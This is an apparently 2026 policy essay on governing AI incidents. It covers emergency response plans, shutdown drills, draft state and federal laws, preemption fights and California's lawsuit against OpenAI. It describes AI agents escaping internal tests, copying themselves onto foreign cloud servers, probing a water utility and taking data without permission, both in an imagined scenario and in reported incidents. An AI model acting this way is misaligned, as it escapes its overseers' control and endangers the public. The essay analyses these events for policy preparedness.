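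The public also needs a reliable source of information. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by someone with five years' experience in emergency humanitarian response, asks who would speak to people while false messages filled their feeds. In Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026), researchers recommend that chatbots display prominent warnings when users ask about an unfolding crisis. Such warnings would be useful in any disaster, especially one where people suspect the chatbot itself. Governments should decide in advance which official speaks first, and that person should be willing to admit what is still unknown.

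### The first 72 hours of an imagined emergency

Suppose that on a Friday evening an engineer at a Californian AI company sees that agents running on an unreleased model have broken out of an internal test. They have opened accounts with two cloud companies, one American and one Irish, and are probing the control system of a water utility in Ohio. Nobody has been harmed.

**The first 12 hours.** The company cuts the agents off from its servers, which stops most of them. This takes six hours instead of one because no law required the company to rehearse it. The company's lawyers aren't sure that lives are at imminent risk, so they don't know whether SB 53's 24-hour rule applies, and the law doesn't specify which office to call. An employee eventually calls the FBI, where the person on duty records it as an ordinary hacking case. The hotline with trained staff that Wasil and colleagues proposed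 in 2024 would have been useful here.

**Hours 12 to 24.** A few agents are still active in Ireland, which suggests they have copied a model onto the server there. Federal officials want the company's logs and a copy of the model. CAISI can test the model if the company agrees. The FBI can seek a warrant, but a warrant only covers evidence of a crime and wouldn't require engineers to explain how the model behaves. The roles in an ordinary cyberattack are fairly clear, with the FBI pursuing the attacker and CISA helping the victim, but neither agency is responsible for controlling an AI company's model. The White House's Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy, but it is unclear whether it also runs emergencies.

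**Between hours 24 and 48**, investigators suspect that a model the company already sells has the same fault. The company disagrees and keeps selling it. No federal official has clear authority to order a restriction, and California's proposal isn't law. The EU's AI Office can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but only after gathering enough evidence to justify it. The Irish cloud company could close the account voluntarily. If it refuses, American officials have to ask the Irish authorities, who may be hearing about the incident for the first time.

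**Hours 48 to 72.** The story leaks, and a rumour spreads that China has poisoned the water. The utility, the company, CISA and the White House all issue statements that don't quite agree. This would be a good moment to use the US–China channel. In Congress, members of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus start calling their contacts, as they have planned. Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran chair the caucus, and Lau and colleagues report that its findings would inform Congress's response. Those findings could lead to a better law later, but the caucus can't compel the company to answer or give anyone orders. By Monday evening the Irish server is off, and the company wants to restart its tests. Nobody in government clearly has the power to forbid it, and OpenAI resumed testing after its security incident on 5 July.

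The company could contain most of this emergency by itself, and a competent company probably would. The missing powers matter most between hours 24 and 48, when the company and the government disagree about a product that earns money.

### Checking that a plan works

Emergency powers are of little use to officials who have never practised using them. In *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, Mason describes Britain's War Book of 1939, which set out what each part of the government would do when war began. Mason argues that the government could not have designed the book or carried it out without existing emergency powers and earlier War Books dating back to 1911. Officials preparing for AI incidents have no such series to build on, so their first plan will probably be poor. They should write it soon and expect to revise it.

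Wasil and colleagues suggested that a plan include simple flowcharts, the triggers for activating it, and contact details for AI companies, cloud providers and national security staff. Contact details go out of date quickly. A list that named CAISI's director in April 2026 would have needed at least two corrections by November. Listing a duty desk that is staffed at night is safer than listing a person, and an official can check the whole list in an hour by calling every number. In August, the Governor of California (2026) announced that every state agency would designate an AI cybersecurity officer, which would give Cal OES a contact in each agency.

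Exercises show whether the people on the list can work together. Written evidence to the UK Parliament on the cyber bill distinguishes resilience that organisations document from resilience that they exercise. A tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency, can reveal within an afternoon that two agencies each expect the other to take charge. It won't reveal that a password has expired or that a cloud company's emergency line is closed on Sundays, so some drills should use real systems. The Ohio case above would make a reasonable first exercise, provided participants don't see the later stages in advance.

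Developers should have to demonstrate a shutdown as well as promise one, as California's plan recommends. A good demonstration would begin without warning, outside office hours, and measure the time until the last copy of the model stops. It would include agents running on customers' accounts and copies held by cloud providers, because a company is most likely to forget these. The company could use a model with no customers, or first move its users to an earlier version. An outside tester should then look for anything still running, since the company's dashboard may not list every copy.

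## Having draft laws ready before the incident

Emergency orders and response plans deal with immediate danger. Permanent rules need a legislature, and legislatures are usually slow except in the weeks after a shock. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when people recognise a problem at the same time as somebody has a workable solution and politicians have a reason to act. An incident can make people recognise a problem overnight, but writing a law, finding sponsors and estimating the cost take months. Legislators in a hurry therefore tend to use a text that already exists and has supporters.

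In November 2026, Congress had draft laws ready for a different AI problem, chip exports to China. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had drawn attention to the company's sales there, and members of both parties wanted stricter export controls in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that these members circulated provisions from pending bills, such as the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, though the defence bill was still unfinished at the start of December.

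### What being ready involves

A usable draft needs definitions, a named agency, penalties and a start date. It also has to suit the legislature's procedure. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill. They split it by subject instead. Anyone who wants a quick vote after an incident should split the draft in advance and put the most urgent rules in a short bill that one committee can handle.

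A bill also needs sponsors who will still have influence when the incident comes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft's safety rules. That balance was useful because control of the House then changed, and Obernolte, who wrote the bill as a member of the majority, will be in the minority from January.

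Cost estimates are easy to neglect. Obernolte withdrew his amendment to give CAISI $100 million because nobody could say how much it needed, and an estimate prepared beforehand might have answered that question. California requires an estimate for every proposed ballot measure. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature on budgets, reviewed a measure to create an independent commission with authority over frontier AI companies. So six months before the attack on Hugging Face, officials had begun to consider what a new regulator would involve.

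It helps to draft one version of a law for a small incident and another for a large one. After a break-in that hurts nobody, legislators might accept wider reporting duties and a requirement to keep logs. After an incident with many deaths, they might accept compulsory audits or licences, but they might also rush into something much cruder if no careful draft is available. A drafter can combine the two versions by including the stronger measure in the first law as a standby power. California's November report takes this approach with its proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, stating, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page that quotes this line, calls for the cap now because it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. That is a serious objection to any standby power that officials can use only once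 they have strong evidence.

Finally, legislators need people they can call, and they will call people they already trust. Those people shouldn't all be supporters of the bill. After Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he set up a working group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had prominently opposed the bill. The group's recommendations became the basis for SB 53, and Li's involvement probably made the new bill harder to dismiss as the work of alarmists.

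### What existed before the July attack

Several drafts were available when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. This is what became of them by 2 December 2026:

| Draft | Before the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1047** | Vetoed in September 2024 | Its outside audits and shutdown mechanism returned in the governor's November recommendations |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | Already moving through the legislature in June 2026 | Signed into law, with agencies told to speed up their work on both |
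| **Great American AI Act** | Discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 | Split into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Its main safety rules were in the June draft | Introduced on 23 July, still in committee and being rewritten |
| **Utah HB 286** | Failed in the state senate early in 2026 | Its sponsor plans to bring it back in the coming session |

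SB 813 and AB 1405 are the only drafts in the table that became law after the attack. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. But the two lawmakers were already promoting their bills together on 18 June (Webster, 2026, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*), so both might well have passed without the attack. Both laws are also fairly modest, since neither requires a company to use an auditor, as CalMatters points out.

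### California, from a veto to new bills

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, was the most ambitious of these drafts. It would have required the largest AI developers to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, submit to yearly outside audits, and maintain a way to shut their models down. It would also have made them easier to sue, but only over mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million (Stein and Harris, 2025, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*). Both houses passed it despite fierce industry opposition.

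Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He mainly objected that the bill covered all large models, regardless of how risky their use was, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025).

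The working group he then set up took almost nine months. Its report appeared on 17 June 2025, after more than 60 experts had commented (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*). Three weeks later Wiener used the recommendations to expand SB 53 (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). SB 53 became law that September without the audits, the shutdown mechanism or the liability rules. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes its weakening to technology industry lobbying.

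The second attempt went faster. On 18 September 2026, 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. He asked how to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on the companies' safety frameworks, a shutdown mechanism, and reports of a wider range of incidents. The outside checks and the shutdown mechanism had been in the bill he vetoed. Wiener said he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

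Four outside experts advised on the report, according to the Governor of California. Gillian Hadfield studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems, and Rob Reich had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman had both worked in the White House. While they worked on the report, state lawmakers questioned AI executives and other experts at a hearing (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access.

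The report, released two days late on 18 November, proposes a remedy for that pressure. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself. The state would set minimum safety standards, which companies now largely write for themselves, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research.

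The agencies took two months, while the 2025 working group took almost nine. Having SB 1047 and SB 53 to work from must have helped, but so did the governor's wish for a quick answer.

Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He didn't name them, but Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentions two proposals in circulation. Senator Josh Becker's would regulate the pace of AI development, and McNerney's would set safety standards and require evaluations.

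Newsom also plans an executive order in the week of 7 December, when the new legislature is sworn in, so that agencies can start the administrative work before any bill passes. Drafters elsewhere could copy this, since preparing forms, staff and procedures often delays a law more than the vote does. If legislators change the text, though, the agencies may have to start again.

Newsom would prefer a special session, in which new laws could take effect without the usual wait. But he has only weeks left in office, so the decision will probably fall to Governor-elect Becerra, who has called the report "a starting point that I will build on". As of 2 December, none of the report's recommendations that needed legislation had become law.

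### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

Obernolte, Trahan and their co-sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft of the bill that already had rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. A section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) has the date 21 July in its file name, which suggests that the text was more or less finished when OpenAI made its disclosure.

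The bill covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the same threshold California uses. They would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The duties vary with the developer's size and are lightest for companies that only use AI built by others, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

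The bill would also let a cabinet secretary issue an emergency order restricting a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. Such an order would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage officials from improvising with other powers, as with the export controls on Mythos and Fable, although an agency could still use those powers by giving a different reason.

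The bill then stalled. Saxena reports that on 16 September, Sam Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Trahan and Don Beyer led a similar appeal the same day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

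Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill. According to the summary she released on 19 November, the new version would let stronger state laws stand, whereas the July version would have blocked new state duties on developers. That change addressed one of the main objections to the June draft. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits of companies that use AI to develop new models. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text was still unpublished on 29 November, so the best-prepared federal bill was still unfinished four months after the attack.

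Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures against data centres. This suggests that many were thinking about buildings and electricity rather than escaped AI agents. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the result.

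A party that wins the election still faces the president's veto. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto. Wiblin thinks that compulsory incident reporting to Congress, protection for whistleblowers and shutdown powers might attract such majorities, though he calls the signs less clear than for protecting model weights from theft. This is a good reason to keep a small version of a bill separate from the large one, since a reporting duty might survive a veto by itself but fail as part of a package.

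Legislators have kept drafting bills. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced one that would require the NSA to review powerful models before their release. The agency would have 30 days for a review and could take another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. House Republicans have proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would investigate the causes of major incidents but have no power to regulate, and that nobody would face liability because of its findings. The board would be fairly similar to the US system for investigating plane crashes, and it could do some of the work that California and the AI Incident Reporting Act leave undone.

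### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord did not need a bill, a committee or a cost estimate. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

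The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dismisses its auditor next year will break no law. California's plan would cover some of the same issues, but with licensed auditors and legal duties. Companies that have publicly accepted outside auditors under the accord will find it harder to argue that audits are unworkable, which helps anyone drafting a statute. But the accord also gives opponents of legislation a reason to say that the problem is already being dealt with.

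### How much the drafts mattered

The drafts clearly influenced what politicians proposed. Newsom asked for measures he had vetoed two years earlier, and Congress had a detailed safety bill within two days. It is much less clear whether the drafts led to action that would not have happened otherwise. Outside audits and a way to switch off a dangerous model are fairly obvious ideas, and somebody would probably have suggested both in August 2026 even without SB 1047.

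Attention also lasted longer than people who argue for ready drafts assume. It was still strong enough in November to influence an election, and legislators had time to write new bills. One reason is that the July attack was one of several events: Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed further incidents, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown. A ready draft matters most when attention fades soon after a single incident.

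Industry changed its position during the same months. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026 they asked California to strengthen SB 53. Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, had his own reasons to be seen acting. Because several incidents, an election and the change in industry's position coincided, nobody can say how much difference the drafts made. That will be easier to judge in 2027, when any bills California passes can be compared with the drafts that existed before the attack.

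A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have put state AI policy two years ahead. Nathan Calvin of Encode said more specifically that California could have been setting up compulsory audits by now. That seems right, since auditors take time to train and license, and the state is only now beginning.

### When past disasters led to international agreements

International agreements are a harder test, because no legislature can impose them. Four well-documented cases suggest that what existed before a disaster matters at least as much as its severity.

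In March 1979, a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation. It led to big changes in American regulation but no treaty, since other countries had suffered no harm and saw it as an American problem. By December the US industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which plants inspected one another and compared their performance.

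The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe. Workers at a Swedish plant detected it two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under pressure. Within five months, countries had agreed two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. They could move this fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, employed both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and had the Soviet Union as a member. The nuclear industry then formed a world association modelled on the American institute founded in 1979.

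Preparations to protect the ozone layer began before the ozone hole was reported. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. When researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment programme already had a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had substitutes to sell. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It began with limited cuts to the chemicals and included a way to tighten them.

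COVID-19 was a far larger disaster than any of these, but the agreement that followed was weaker. Negotiators took more than three years to finish the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, which has no direct means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States. Wealthy countries had competed for vaccines, and governments were still arguing about where the virus came from.

Agreement therefore seems more likely when five conditions hold: a trusted technical body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments have compatible interests, and a workable solution is ready. These conditions overlap, and four cases chosen because they are well known can't show how much each one matters. But the conditions help explain why the 2011 Fukushima accident led only to a voluntary action plan, although it had the same severity rating as Chernobyl.

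The July attack had a clear cause but met few of the other conditions. The damage was small, the United States and China are rivals, and no AI body combines expertise and diplomatic standing as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Another incident on the same scale would probably not produce a treaty. A more realistic aim, based on Three Mile Island, is to build something at home that other countries can copy after a worse accident. That took seven years in the nuclear industry.

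### Objections to drafting early

In August 2024 eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". This was accurate, because the models the bill was meant for did not yet exist, but it was a weaker argument for a veto, since any law written before an accident deals with a hypothetical one. After the July attack Mission Local asked the signatories about the letter. Most declined to comment or didn't reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they didn't regret opposing the bill, and Khanna argued that the federal government is the better regulator. That position is reasonable whether or not the risks are real, but two years after the letter Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law.

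A law written early may also be aimed at the wrong danger, as SB 53's list of incidents was. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack, but he wrote the bill and has an interest in saying so. A law written after an incident can have the same problem. Khanna now wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding them for results), which he calls "the exact issue" behind the attack. Careless testing was also to blame, so a law based only on his explanation might not cover the next incident either.

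People who produce a finished bill the week after a disaster can look as if they had hoped for the disaster, and some of them do gain from it. Wiener was running for Congress when the attack became public, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Reporters asked Newsom whether his planned order was meant to influence his successor, and he replied that he was doing his job. Publishing a draft early is the best answer to this suspicion, because a bill published in June can't have been written to exploit an attack in July. Advocates should also say which parts of their bill the incident supports and which it doesn't.

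A weak first law can use up the political will for a stronger one. Stein and Harris thought Newsom's 2024 working group served this purpose. They compared it to the studies tobacco and oil companies used to delay regulation, and predicted that progress on liability would stall until at least 2026. SB 53 passed only three months after they wrote, but liability had been dropped from it. Newsom's office replies that SB 53 was designed to be updated, and in 2026 it did give the agencies a law to build on. The weak law didn't prevent a second attempt in California, though it took a series of cyberattacks to prompt it.

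Opponents of regulation prepare too, and in 2025 and early 2026 they were often quicker than its supporters. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The trade group CCIA had already estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, though the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

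Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it cleared a state house committee with no votes against. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat in the senate. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), he told a panel on 1 December that he will bring the bill back. He will have a finished text and a year of incidents to point to, but he also needs an answer to the White House's letter and a cost estimate to set against CCIA's.

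## Keeping the arrangements in force after attention fades

An AI law can go unrepealed for years without changing what any company does. Congress may override it, legislators may keep postponing its start, companies may decide that none of their incidents qualify, or it may go unenforced. Most of these are easier than repeal because they require few politicians to vote openly for weaker safety rules.

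### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Federal preemption is the most direct threat to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, though Congress has rejected it more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the second attempt.

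President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme, and asked agencies to consider withholding other grants. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration wanted a single national framework to keep pace with China. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

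He was right about the order itself. To defeat a state law, the administration must persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law for it to conflict with. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tried to get around this problem by proposing a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with "a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the task force's challenges or the FTC's theory as something to watch for.

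Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court ruled on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since Colorado's legislators already had doubts about the act and had postponed it once.

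In June, six months after the president's warning, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that other states were increasingly regulating AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the technology trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. Federal pressure therefore seems to work best where support for a law is already weak.

### A three-year freeze or a federal floor

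Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive order can't do. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office which said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft itself did not distinguish federalizing those laws from preempting them. State attorneys general could still have enforced the new federal standards.

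Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum for AI rules into a maximum. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, Broadband Breakfast reports. They expected technology companies to use the freeze to challenge state measures in court.

The freeze would have expired after three years, in theory restoring the state laws. But by then Cal OES might have moved its staff to other work, companies would have stopped filing, and the laws' definitions would describe models several generations old. The draft's audit and transparency duties would have expired at the same time. If Congress had renewed the freeze but not the duties, developers would have had no federal or state rules to follow in those areas. A safer draft would end the freeze automatically if the federal duties lapse.

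The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. Its Section 9(b) would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Because the ban covered only new obligations, it might have left SB 53 in force but blocked the wider reporting duty that California proposed in November.

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's November rewrite instead uses "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. But it can be unclear which law is stricter. If the federal law covered more kinds of incident and California's had the shorter deadline, a court comparing the laws as a whole could rule either way, and a company might delay reporting while it argued the point. Congress could avoid this by having companies follow the stricter rule on each matter, such as the deadline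 or the list of events. That would be more complicated for companies, but they could build one form that satisfies every state.

### The case for one rule and the case for several

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, told the panel Keith covered on 1 December that states could define AI products differently and make conflicting demands. His example was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. Smaller businesses might withdraw from some states because they couldn't afford to comply.

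That is a good argument about AI law in general but a weak one about incident reporting. A small business doesn't train models with 10^26 operations, and California, New York and Illinois already define a critical safety incident in the same words. A better reason for a federal reporting duty is that federal officials can use classified information and speak to other governments, which Cal OES can't easily do. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

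The case for state laws rests on timing, because states acted while Congress didn't and can try different approaches before anyone knows which works. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. State laws also limit the damage if a federal administration neglects the subject, as has happened with CAISI. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts.

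For incident reporting, a federal floor is better for now than a freeze on state rules. The July attack showed that the definition shared by three states was too narrow, and a freeze would stop states from trying a replacement just when they have several real cases to test it on. Companies could still file one federal report and attach whatever else a state requires.

### Start dates that keep moving

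Legislators can weaken a law for a while by postponing it. The EU did this in July, when its Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Utah did the same with Fiefia's Digital Choice Act, which would let people move their data between social media services and now starts in July 2027.

Postponement is sometimes justified, because companies can't follow an unfinished technical standard and an unprepared office will handle the first reports badly. But each postponement gives opponents another chance to rewrite the law, as they did in Colorado, and companies that prepared on time have spent money their competitors saved.

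A fixed start date creates the opposite risk, that the duty begins before the guidance is ready. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring only a short notice to an existing office from that date. The notice needs no technical standard, so only the detailed report has to wait for the guidance.

### A reporting law that may produce no reports

SB 53 took effect on time, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. According to Mission Local, she added that it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for a report. It is fine to pass a law before anyone needs it, but if Cal OES receives no reports, nobody can tell whether there were no serious incidents, the definition was too narrow, or companies ignored the law.

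OpenAI told the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. SB 53 requires a report of a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so most or all of these events probably fell outside that clause. A lack of reports is therefore hard to trust as a sign that developers have kept control of their systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

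A simple remedy would be to require a senior executive to sign a yearly statement that the company has checked its records and either reported every qualifying incident or found none. This would cost little, and an executive who has to sign the statement will probably ask what the company's engineers have seen.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The complaint is part of a lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The complaint names OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its business, OpenAI Group PBC. Its title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither law was written with AI in mind, and the nuisance provision dates from 1872.

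The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public, even if nobody intended to lie. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company allowed agents into other organisations' systems without permission. In one such incident in June, according to the state, OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites.

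A public nuisance is something that harms or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, adds that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

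The nuisance claim is probably harder to win, because most of the people at risk have suffered no harm so far. The deception claim depends on more ordinary evidence of what OpenAI said and what its staff knew at the time.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test its models safely. He also wants the company to return money it gained through unfair practices, give up the resulting profits, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would still matter more than the fine.

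OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company took misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists what OpenAI says it has done since July, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards.

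Pusateri has a point, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed breakouts too. But that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, which could be true whatever its competitors did. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

### What general law can and can't replace

Laws against deception and nuisance cover conduct that no legislator foresaw, so Bonta didn't have to fit the July attack into one of SB 53's four categories. These laws are already in force, so their start can't be postponed, and they are useful in states without an AI law. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have kept generally applicable state law in place. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding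 Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) reports that a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company.

Lawsuits are slow. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and the case could take years. California counties and cities brought a nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled it for $305 million in 2019. A lawsuit like that can punish a company and pay for repairs, but it is too slow to serve as a warning to another company whose agents are already escaping.

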